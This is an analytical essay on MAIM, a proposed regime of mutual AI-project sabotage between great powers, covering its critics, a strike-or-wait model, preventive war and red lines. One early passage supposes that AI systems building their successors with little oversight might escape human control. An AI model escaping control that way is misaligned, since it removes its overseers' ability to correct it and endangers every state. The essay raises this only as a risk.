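# Preemption incentives and crisis instability in mutual AI sabotage deterrence

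## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping the peace between great powers while they develop advanced artificial intelligence. Each power threatens to sabotage any AI project that could give one country lasting dominance, and each refrains from starting such a project because it expects to be sabotaged. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 and revised in April. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Critics soon responded that such threats would tempt frightened governments to strike early, causing the crises the proposal is meant to prevent.

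Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. MAIM is the deterrence part of their paper. The center's staff also describe parts on nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists) and competitiveness (using AI to build national strength) in their *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

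### From superintelligence to sabotage

Superintelligence, in this debate, means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could put superhuman AI scientists and engineers to work on weapons. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name missile defenses, drones and destructive cyberweapons as candidates. They emphasize the pace of invention more than any single weapon, because rivals might learn to counter one invention, but the leader would already have fielded the next. At the extreme, the leader could neutralize a rival's nuclear forces. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist effectively.

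The argument depends on the gap in AI capability between states rather than on how capable any one system is. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, puts China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. If rivals stayed that close, neither would have much to fear. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a small gap could widen abruptly through an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A state that began this a few months ahead might gain a lead that no rival could close. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they consider ample time for rivals to disrupt it.

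A recursion could also go wrong for the state that runs it. People would give AI systems broad license to build the next generation with little oversight, so the systems might escape human control. That would threaten every state, including the developer's allies. A government therefore has reason to fear the failure of a rival's project as well as its success, and promises from the rival would not help much. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends would not reassure Russia's leaders.

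But the two fears cover every case only if a state that keeps control of its superintelligence also pulls far ahead, and Wildeford and Delaney give reasons why it might not. Progress may come without a sudden jump, a rival may steal the leading model, and a nuclear power may protect its arsenal well enough to keep it usable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that no government can base its security on the hope that they are wrong.

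Frightened governments would also have the means to act. Frontier AI depends on data centers too large and hot to bury easily, on laboratories with lax security, and on a chip supply chain that a strong state could block for months or years. On this argument, states with both the fear and the means will disable a threatening project rather than wait for it to finish. That prospect should deter bids for dominance, because a government that expects its rivals to wreck its bid has little to gain by making one. Deterrence therefore requires the government to believe that its rivals would really act and that their sabotage would work.

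### The escalation ladder and its upkeep

The authors arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, an ordered list from mild to severe. It has five rungs:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what a rival's AI project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage: a state secretly interferes with the project so that it goes slowly or badly.
3. Overt cyberattack: a state disrupts the project over computer networks in a way the rival cannot miss.
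4. Kinetic attack: a state uses physical force, such as a missile strike on a data center.
5. Broader hostilities: the conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A ladder lets a state show growing alarm in small steps and leaves the other side room to back down before the next one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) observes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that climbing the ladder also changes how the deterrence works. Sabotaging the project itself is deterrence by denial, because it dissuades a government by making the project likely to fail. Broader hostilities are deterrence by punishment, because they would hurt a government even if its project succeeded. Delaney's longer list of steps, in his December 2025 review *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ends with nuclear detonations, though he thinks the severe steps are far less likely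 than the mild ones.

The authors call the standoff potentially stable and say that keeping it so could take care. They and their colleagues recommend that states:

- explain the ladder to rivals in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the opening of a war;
- say which AI projects would provoke sabotage, with an intelligence recursion as the main example, and refine these red lines in talks between governments;
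- tie any sabotage to concrete national security interests;
- learn to tell threatening projects from ordinary ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that merely runs consumer services;
- build large data centers away from cities;
- maintain the ability to watch rivals' projects and to sabotage them;
- refrain from drastic hardening, which means burying, dispersing or securing AI projects so well that rivals could no longer reach them;
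- open projects to outside checks, for instance through location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to help secure inspections, since a government that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in. They regard the arrangement as temporary and hope it will hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to something they can verify better.

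### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from people at American research organizations, writing in a personal capacity. In March 2025, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that neither side could tell when the other's project had become dangerous, and that the result could be a hair-trigger balance of terror. In April, Abecassis tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and concluded that it fell short, mainly because rivals could not monitor the limits it sets. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared it point by point with nuclear deterrence and concluded that it lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. Jason Ross Arnold, in a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has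 an Observability Problem* (2025), warned that each country would either miss a rival's real breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake.

Hendrycks wrote the main reply in September 2025 with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. Both the reply and Arnold's critique appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which Hendrycks edits and the center funds. Hendrycks and Khoja agree with several of the critics' worries but attribute them to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM.

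Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that each make its society and AI industry hard to cripple. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of advanced AI, whatever course it takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

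### Retaliation after an attack, sabotage before one

Much of the disagreement concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two sides could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability, and they call it secure when the enemy cannot destroy it first, for example because some of the missiles are on submarines the enemy cannot find. Attacking first then gains nothing, because the attacker would still be destroyed, and a government can wait during a confrontation because its weapons would survive an attack. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in such a confrontation. Wildeford and Delaney say it also helped that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, that the victim can see it coming and knows who sent it, that retaliation would almost certainly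 get through, and that both sides understand all this.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens action before any attack, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja fully accept this contrast and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They also use it to dismiss objections from Wildeford and Delaney, who had asked whether a state could still retaliate after an AI-enabled attack and whether it would know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither ability, because states disrupt a project when they come to see it as an imminent threat, and the prospect of disruption can deter even if nobody learns who caused it.

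That answer is reasonable but incomplete, and Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the same contrast. He argues that the Cold War peace rested on the futility of a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes. MAD also leaves cities open to attack while keeping weapons safe, but MAIM leaves the AI projects themselves open to attack. It fails once a state protects them too well, which explains the otherwise odd advice not to harden them.

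The timing of sabotage matters most for instability. A state under MAIM must carry out its threat before a rival wins a decisive strategic advantage, because the rival could then block the response, whereas a state under MAD can still retaliate after suffering the attack it fears. The MAIM threat therefore works only until some point in the rival's progress that nobody can predict. Writers on MAIM sometimes call such sabotage preemption (striking because an attack seems imminent) and sometimes prevention (striking because the other side will be too strong later), which carry quite different risks.

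### A forecast and a recommendation

People use "MAIM" for two claims. The descriptive claim is that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that this will hold such bids back. The normative claim is that states should maintain this condition, even if doing so leaves their own AI projects exposed. Proponents tend to make both claims at once. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME op-ed that presented the idea to general readers, they write that "we expect it will become the default regime" and then immediately turn to what the United States must do to make it work.

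Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs its description with its recommendation. A commenter defending the paper beneath their essay granted that it could have been clearer. The commenter said the description rests on present facts: frontier projects need huge concentrations of computing power, security is poor, and strong states can both watch such projects and cripple them. The recommendation, in the commenter's view, concerns what states should do as those facts change, for example if AI development needs less centralized computing or if governments start to guard it like a weapons program.

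Delaney gives the most detailed breakdown of the claims. For the case of an American lead, he divides the forecast into three premises, each conditional on the ones before it. He gives about 70% to China expecting near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, about 60% to China then attacking American AI projects, and about 60% to the United States then backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplying these gives roughly 25%. The probabilities are one analyst's judgments, with little or no data behind them. The second premise also counts as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. His 25% therefore largely excludes the proposal's ideal outcome, in which the threat alone is enough and nobody attacks.

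A person can accept the forecast and still reject the recommendation. Delaney compares worlds in which sabotage escalates to nuclear war, sabotage forces a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Which one someone prefers depends on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much they mind sharing the future with China. People who prefer MAIM to an American race would put data centers in remote places and stop short of the tightest cybersecurity so that rivals can see in, while people who prefer the race would harden the data centers and promise severe retaliation for any attack.

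The critics dispute different claims. Wildeford and Delaney examine only the forecast, and doubt it. Mazarr also doubts the forecast, but he rejects the recommendation too and wants governments to renounce such attacks. Abecassis's MIRI essay keeps the idea of deterrence but sets the limits much earlier, at the making of advanced chips and the concentration of computing power. Arnold thinks MAIM could work if states learned to observe each other better. The objection that MAIM breeds crises applies mainly to the recommendation. If the forecast is right, governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects even if they do not adopt MAIM as a policy.

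## Preemption, prevention and the choice between striking and waiting

The strength of that temptation, and what could relieve it, depend on what a government fears. A government tempted by preemption fears an attack, so learning that none is coming can reassure it. That would do little to reassure a government tempted by prevention, which fears its rival's growth.

### Two motives for going first

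Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of American thinking about nuclear strategy, gave the classic account of preemption in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, yet either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It requires an advantage to shooting first. Without that advantage, each man could wait and see, and the encounter would have crisis stability.

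Prevention does not require such a standoff. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, notes that standard definitions of preventive war amount to a state fighting now because that looks better than fighting later. He defines preventive attack more broadly, to include cyberattacks and other acts short of war that weaken an adversary before a possible conflict.

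Use-it-or-lose-it pressure can motivate either preemption or prevention. A commander feels it when the enemy may destroy his missiles on the ground, and so does a government that can reach a rival's data center this year but perhaps not next year. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to feel the second kind of pressure and be tempted to act before they lose the chance.

Writers on MAIM mostly use the language of preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja expect capable nations to threaten to "preemptively sabotage" dangerous projects, and call the arrangement "AI preemption". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write of "preventive sabotage" in their abstract and of preemptive strikes elsewhere. By the usual definitions, nearly all of this is prevention. A rival that starts an intelligence recursion has attacked nobody, and months may pass before it could use the results. The American campaign against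 Iran's nuclear program, to which they compare MAIM, was also preventive, because it aimed to keep Iran from getting a bomb rather than to forestall an Iranian attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja could defend the word "preemption", since they have states disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat. But the threat is imminent only in the sense that the rival may soon have the capability. "Preemption" would fit if the rival meant to attack as soon as its superintelligence was ready, and to judge that, a government would need to know the rival's intentions as well as the state of its laboratories. The choice of word also matters because many people accept that a state may strike an enemy that is about to attack, but far fewer accept that it may strike one that might become dangerous. It is therefore easier to claim that sabotage is self-defense in cases of preemption than in most of the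 cases MAIM covers.

### Why a promise of restraint may not help

If war is costly for everyone, two governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave one reason they sometimes fail, which is that a state may be unable to commit itself. A rising power can promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong nothing forces it to keep the promise. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war even when neither side misjudges anything.

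For example, two states divide something worth 100 this decade and 100 the next, and one of them is in decline. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of taking everything for both decades, but it loses 20 in the fighting. War is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to it. If it keeps the peace, it will be so weak next decade that it can hold on to only 10. The rising state can offer it at most the whole 100 today, so peace is worth at most 110 and the declining state fights.

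A split of 125 to the declining state and 75 to the rising one would be better than war for both, since the rising state expects at most 60 from fighting. But the rising state would then have to give up at least 25 next decade, when nobody will be able to extract more than 10 from it. A smaller shift in power would make a deal possible. If the declining state could still hold 30 next decade, for example, peace would be worth 130 to it.

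A lead in superintelligence would be an extreme case of such a shift. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two difficulties. First, incentives that bind a government now may look trivial after it has gained enormous power. If breaking a promise would do some harm to a state's reputation but let it dominate the world, an aggressive government would make the promise, wait, and break it. Second, governments change. Even a rival who believes the current president may doubt the next one, or may doubt that anyone's good intentions would survive the chance to dominate.

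They are still more hopeful than Hendrycks and Khoja, who, they point out, do not consider that a state might deliberately cultivate trust. To have reason to attack, a rival would have to believe that AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it against that rival. Doubt about any of these reduces the reassurance needed to prevent an attack. A rival that expects to eventually catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

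Fearon doubts that the shift would be so large. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not let a state safely conquer a nuclear-armed opponent whose forces are properly configured, because the opponent could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If governments shared his view, the commitment problem would be no larger than in ordinary great-power rivalry. But they may not, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

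### A model of striking or waiting

Suppose a government assigns probability *p* to its rival heading for a decisive lead. If the rival gets that lead, the government suffers a loss *L*. Sabotage causes the government a loss *C* from the operation, the rival's response and the risk of escalation, even if the suspicion was wrong. Sabotage now would succeed with probability *s1*. The government can instead wait, learn whether its suspicion is right, and sabotage the rival only if it is. By then sabotage would succeed with probability *s2*.

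If the government strikes now, it pays *C* for certain and suffers *L* if the rival is racing and the sabotage fails:

C + p(1 − s1)L

If it waits, it pays nothing when the suspicion was wrong. When the suspicion was right, it pays *C* and runs the later risk of failure:

p[C + (1 − s2)L]

Striking now is better when its expected cost is lower, which simplifies to:

p/(1 − p) > C/((s1 − s2)L)

The left side is the odds that the rival is racing. The right side is the loss from striking a harmless rival, divided by the loss the government avoids by striking a dangerous one early instead of late.

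Suppose, for illustration, that *L* = 100, *C* = 20 and *s1* = 0.8. If waiting would cut the chance of success to *s2* = 0.3, the government should strike once it is about 29% sure that the rival is racing. If waiting would cut it only to 0.7, the threshold rises to about 67%. If waiting would not reduce it at all, there is no reason to strike early, however strong the suspicion. A government that sees a 50% chance that the rival is racing expects to lose 30 by striking now. By waiting, it expects to lose 45 if *s2* is 0.3 and 25 if *s2* is 0.7, so it should strike in the first case and wait in the second.

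The threshold for striking now never falls below 25%. Once *s2* drops below 0.2, a late strike is no longer worthwhile, so the government compares striking now with never striking. Fear of a closing window can lead a government to strike on thin evidence, but under these assumptions it cannot justify striking on a 10% suspicion.

*p* depends on the three beliefs that Patell and Guest list. If a government treated them as independent and gave each a 50% chance of being true, *p* would be 12.5%, below the floor. To reach 25%, it would need to be about 63% sure of each. Advocates of MAIM tend to treat all three as obvious to any competent government, so they may overstate how ready governments are to act.

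Waiting is valuable only because it brings information. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it will face the same guess later with a worse chance of success, so it should strike now whenever striking is worthwhile at all, which at these numbers means above 25%. In an intermediate case, the government has an even chance of learning the truth by waiting, and if it doesn't, it decides later using its original guess.

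| Chance that waiting reveals the truth | Threshold if s2 = 0.3 | Threshold if s2 = 0.7 | Threshold if s2 = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 67% | no reason to strike early |
| 50% | 27% | 50% | no reason to strike early |
| 0% | 25% | 25% | 25%, but striking later is as good |

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that treats mutual sabotage as one possible future, stability requires that each side can see enough of the other's project and can sabotage it, and states could increase both abilities. In this table, the two abilities depend on each other. Perfect information raises the threshold from 25% to 67% when the window stays mostly open, but only to 29% when the window is closing fast (*s2* = 0.3). Better intelligence about a rival does little to make a government more patient if it expects to be unable to act on that intelligence.

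How much the attacker loses by carrying out sabotage (*C*) matters as much as the window. If *C* is 2 instead of 20, as might be true of quiet interference that nobody traces, the thresholds with full information fall to about 4% when *s2* is 0.3 and about 17% when it is 0.7. If *C* is above 80, no strike is worthwhile, even against a rival that is certain to be racing. Mueller makes the same point in a footnote, arguing that attackers who would lose little have little reason not to try, even when the chance of success is tiny. The model therefore predicts early action mainly on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. It gives much weaker support to the fear that governments would rush to fire missiles on a suspicion.

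Several of the model's assumptions favor waiting. One is that a government learns the truth in time to act on it, but it might learn of a recursion only after the rival has finished it. Another is that *C* stays constant, but a rival close to superintelligence might retaliate much harder. If *C* were 40 instead of 20 for late sabotage, the threshold for *s2* = 0.7 would drop from 67% to 40%.

Other assumptions in the model favor striking. A successful strike removes the danger for good, but real sabotage may only delay a project, and a victim that rebuilds in a year then has a motive to hide the new project. The model also omits negotiation, inspection and a faster program of one's own, which a government could pursue while it waits. The probabilities are another weak point, because a government would be guessing at *p* from evidence that could mislead it in either direction.

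### Whether Schelling's reciprocal fear applies

So far the government in the model has feared the rival's future power, not an attack on itself. Critics who call MAIM a hair-trigger arrangement usually mean something closer to Schelling's burglar example, in which each side strikes because it expects the other to. That possibility depends on what a first strike would protect.

A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives payoffs for a military standoff. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. A side that strikes while the other holds back gets −2, because the victim retaliates. If both strike, each gets −4, and a side that holds back while the other strikes gets −5. Each side therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, but prefers to strike if it expects a strike, because hitting first may destroy some of the weapons that would have hit it. With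 these numbers, a government does better by striking if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to strike. The post argues that the AI race has much the same structure.

The analogy is weak for sabotage of AI projects because the difference between −4 and −5 comes from disarming the enemy, and disabling a data center does not disarm anyone. The rival still has its missiles, submarines and cyber units, and it can retaliate against the first striker's data centers as easily as before. If the −4 becomes −5, expecting to be struck gives a government no reason to strike. It might want to sabotage the rival's project to avoid falling behind after losing its own, but it can do that after it has been struck. In this respect MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence more than its critics allow, because a state whose AI project has been sabotaged can still sabotage its rival's.

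That reassurance holds only while the AI project is separate from the weapons. If a country's cyber forces run on the same models and data centers as its research, destroying a data center also weakens its ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues write that AI could undermine an adversary's cyber defenses and threaten its command and control, and they also list the fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. The more a state's offensive strength depends on its frontier AI, the closer a strike on that AI comes to a disarming strike, and the more fully Schelling's logic applies.

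A state that leads in AI and expects sabotage could also attack the rival's means of carrying it out before the rival uses them. Mueller includes this among the options for protecting an AI program, though it risks setting off a major war. If the follower anticipates such an attack, it has reason to act while it still can. Each side would then fear losing the weapons themselves, which is the ordinary problem of crisis stability.

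Mueller also mentions a simpler case, a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in which either side attacks the other's AI sector to coerce it or weaken its forces. The AI race need not be the cause of such a war. But governments already expecting to fight would have less reason to spare each other's data centers, and *C* would fall because much of the harm from escalation would already have occurred.

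Recent formal work on the race differs on whether fear plays any role. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by harming the other whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation would give both the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, the possibility of preemptive strikes and repeated play makes the competition worse, even though repetition often makes cooperation easier in such games. However, Root finds that shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

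Root's game and the forum post's payoffs differ on whether a government would want to sabotage a rival that it knew to be harmless. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, even if fully reassured, whereas in the forum post's game it would not, so governments could end a crisis by reassuring each other. Covert interference may well resemble the prisoner's dilemma, since states spy on and hack each other even in quiet times. Missile strikes on a nuclear power almost certainly do not, because the harm to the attacker would far outweigh any gain from slowing a harmless competitor.

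*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "preemption" in yet another sense, for deploying AGI before a rival does. The paper compares this race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize exceeds a threshold:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here *I* is the cost of acting, *D* is the damage from nuclear retaliation, and π is the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy. With *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, a strike that is 90% likely to disarm the enemy is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 122. If the probability is only 10%, the prize must exceed 9,100. Greater damage from retaliation also raises this threshold, and in this sense more destructive weapons discourage a first strike.

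In the paper's model of the AGI race, the corresponding threshold does not depend on *D*. Holding back does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the other player can cause it anyway, so the prospect of disaster no longer encourages a player to wait. The comparison depends on the absence of a credible second strike in the AGI race. Proponents of MAIM would presumably respond that sabotage beforehand supplies the missing penalty. If it does, going first is penalized again, but the penalty then depends on a rival's willingness to strike early, which brings back the incentives in the previous model.

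### How the target's precautions move the threshold

The strike-or-wait model holds the rival's behavior fixed, but a real rival would react. A government that expects sabotage has reason to conceal its project, move it somewhere safer, or finish it sooner. All of these lower *s2*, the chance that a later strike would work.

Suppose the other side is 50% sure that a project is dangerous and expects *s2* to be 0.7. It waits because the threshold for striking is 67%. The target, worried about a strike, then begins to hide the project. This makes a late attack less likely to succeed, and *s2* falls to 0.3. The threshold drops to 29%, so the other side now has reason to strike at once.

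Hiding also makes it harder to learn the truth by waiting, which lowers the threshold again. It may also raise *p*, because precautions look suspicious. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival who hardens its project and shrugs off demands for openness and talks would give other states "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. But a government that only feared sabotage would harden its project in much the same way, so an observer who treats precautions as proof of ambition will be wrong whenever the threat of sabotage caused them.

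By contrast, if a project is already so secure that a strike has only a 0.3 chance of working both today and next year, *s1* and *s2* are equal and nobody gains by hurrying. The danger lies in the transition, when a rival can see the protection being built and can still hit the site. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss attacks on hardened facilities during construction. This is a reason to advise against starting a visible hardening program, as they do, but a much weaker reason to remove existing protection or to refrain from improving it gradually.

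### States without a strong program, and several possible strikers

Most of the debate assumes two countries with comparable AI programs, each able to sabotage the other's. Hendrycks and Khoja briefly raise a harder case, in which a country with a weak program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Unlike China, such a country cannot hope to catch up, so its loss *L* if someone else wins is closer to total. It also has little AI of its own for a victim to sabotage in return, so *C* is lower for quiet operations. Once the quiet options run out, it can only use its nuclear arsenal or attack conventionally, and *C* is extremely high for both. If *C* were 60 for a preventive war with a 0.8 chance of stopping the project, and there were no later opportunity to act, the government would need to be 75% sure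 of the danger before fighting. That is a high threshold, though a country in this position might reach it during an openly declared recursion.

Rivals can keep a losing state from attacking by leaving it some chance of winning the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against an American crash program to build superintelligence, lists conditions under which the United States could pursue one without a serious risk of great-power war. One is that China thinks its chance of winning is good enough that it doesn't attack. Another is that the United States keeps its progress so secret that its adversaries misjudge it. The paper also cites a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A war game is weak evidence about what governments would do, since it reflects what its players found plausible, but this one fits the idea that the losing side is more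 likely to attack.

China may have better options than Russia. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, copy the results through espionage, and put them to use more effectively. A preventive attack would then be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company. Either possibility would reduce China's expected loss from an American lead, and therefore its temptation to strike.

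The risk of a mistaken strike also grows with the number of governments able to carry one out. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a project goes ahead only if every capable rival tolerates it, since any one of them could disable it. This strengthens deterrence, but it also weakens stability, because the most frightened government decides whether an attack happens. If each of five governments had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmless project and attacking it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the general problem that a group acts too often when any member can act alone.

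The calculation overstates the danger if governments watch one another. A government that expects another to attack may wait and let it, and a government that sees four better-informed rivals doing nothing should doubt its own alarm. Their mistakes would also tend to coincide, since they would be reading many of the same signs. But a covert attack by one state can be blamed on another, and the victim may retaliate against the wrong country. This is less likely with only two states because there are fewer suspects.

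### What past wars suggest

Preemptive wars are rare. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), counted only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter thought that the political damage of looking like the aggressor usually restrained leaders who had a military reason to strike first. His count leaves out near misses, and three cases are too few to show much about what makes preemption likely, but their rarity is evidence against the idea that mutual fear routinely drives governments to war. Mueller likewise considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not begin by accident, since somebody has to decide that force is a good idea.

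The record on prevention is less comforting. Rendall and colleagues note that, since Thucydides, writers on international relations have blamed wars on shifting power. The closest parallel to MAIM is the effort to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and two formal studies of it are especially relevant.

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, starts from the fact that states usually choose to build up their military power, whereas Powell's declining state faces a rival whose power grows on its own. If everyone can see the choice, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is no war, which is very nearly the theory of MAIM. But if a state can build in secret, it may try to present its rivals with a finished weapon, and the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely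 states are to wage it against a country that is not building anything. They illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. This result is a problem for MAIM's advice to keep AI projects easy to sabotage, because that advice makes preventive action more effective. The advice helps only if states can also see each other's projects well.

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models the choice between striking and waiting over time. One state works toward a weapon while another follows its progress through imperfect intelligence. The observer can tolerate the early stages and consider force when it believes the program is close to success. Waiting makes sense because a nuclear program usually takes years and a late attack can still work, so *s2* stays high for most of the program. An intelligence recursion that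 took months would leave much less time to wait.

Sabotage short of war has been more common than these wars. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The sabotage itself did not start a war in any of these cases, which supports the forecast that states would interfere with dangerous AI projects. The cases are weaker evidence that states could safely sabotage each other's projects. Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the operation against North Korea was covert. None of the three targets could have harmed its saboteur as badly as China and the United States could harm each other.

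Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most direct assessment for AI. It works through three scenarios and judges the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their later RAND edition in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), and reports that they consider four variables: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The first three correspond roughly to *L*, the success probabilities and *C*. Belief that conflict is inevitable raises the expected loss from letting the rival grow. They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, with a lasting benefit for whoever develops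 it first.

Those are the beliefs that MAIM's proponents want governments to hold. Clark notes that this creates a dilemma, because leaders who better understand how powerful AI might become may be more tempted to attack. The RAND paper suggests dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers so that preventive attacks would take more resources and achieve less, which is almost the opposite of what MAIM recommends.

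They also conclude that a preventive war is more likely to begin as an attempt to keep a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to stop one. This reverses the MAIM scenario, in which the laggards attack the leader. A state that already had AGI might have better weapons and less to fear from retaliation, and it would know how much it stood to lose if a rival caught up. MAIM is meant to keep any state from getting that far, but a state that did would be the best placed to carry out the sabotage.

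## Ambiguous red lines

The strike-or-wait model assumed that a rival is either heading for a decisive lead or not. A real government would first have to decide which activities count as heading for such a lead, and then tell its rival, because a threat cannot deter a government that does not know what would trigger it. Critics of MAIM doubt that AI research offers a good place to draw this line.

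### What a red line has to do

Abecassis gives the most careful version of the objection. In his account, a state deters an action by attaching a cost to it, and a red line marks the point at which the other side will have to pay. Three of his seven conditions for success concern the line:

1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line and detect a crossing.
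3. The deterring state can communicate the line clearly.

A nuclear launch meets all three, and Wildeford and Delaney see nothing comparable in AI development. They add that for countries outside the official nuclear club, building a bomb is itself the red line, which is also fairly clear and visible. Enriching uranium is gradual, much like improving AI, but inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has and how enriched it is. AI has no such units. Rendall and colleagues write that it "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

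Without a line that meets these conditions, a government developing AI cannot know which projects are safe to pursue, and its rival cannot know when to act.

MAIM's proponents have described the trigger in several ways. In TIME they wrote of a nation "on the cusp" of wielding superintelligent AI. In their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues object to destabilizing AI projects. Its appendix, as Abecassis notes, also lists "critical capabilities" that include highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks has since emphasized the intelligence recursion. A foreign official who read all of this could not tell whether a model that excelled only at hacking would provoke an attack.

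Explaining the line to a foreign ministry would not be enough either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM works only if key stakeholders already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". In the United States, those stakeholders include the heads of private companies because, as Delaney observes, they make many of the key decisions about AI.

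### Whether an intelligence recursion is a usable limit

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the intelligence recursion gives MAIM a useful red line, and they distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research. If a huge fleet of AI systems were developing the next generation on its own, they say, disruption would clearly be warranted. Few people who accept the rest of their argument would disagree about that case, but cases short of it are harder to judge.

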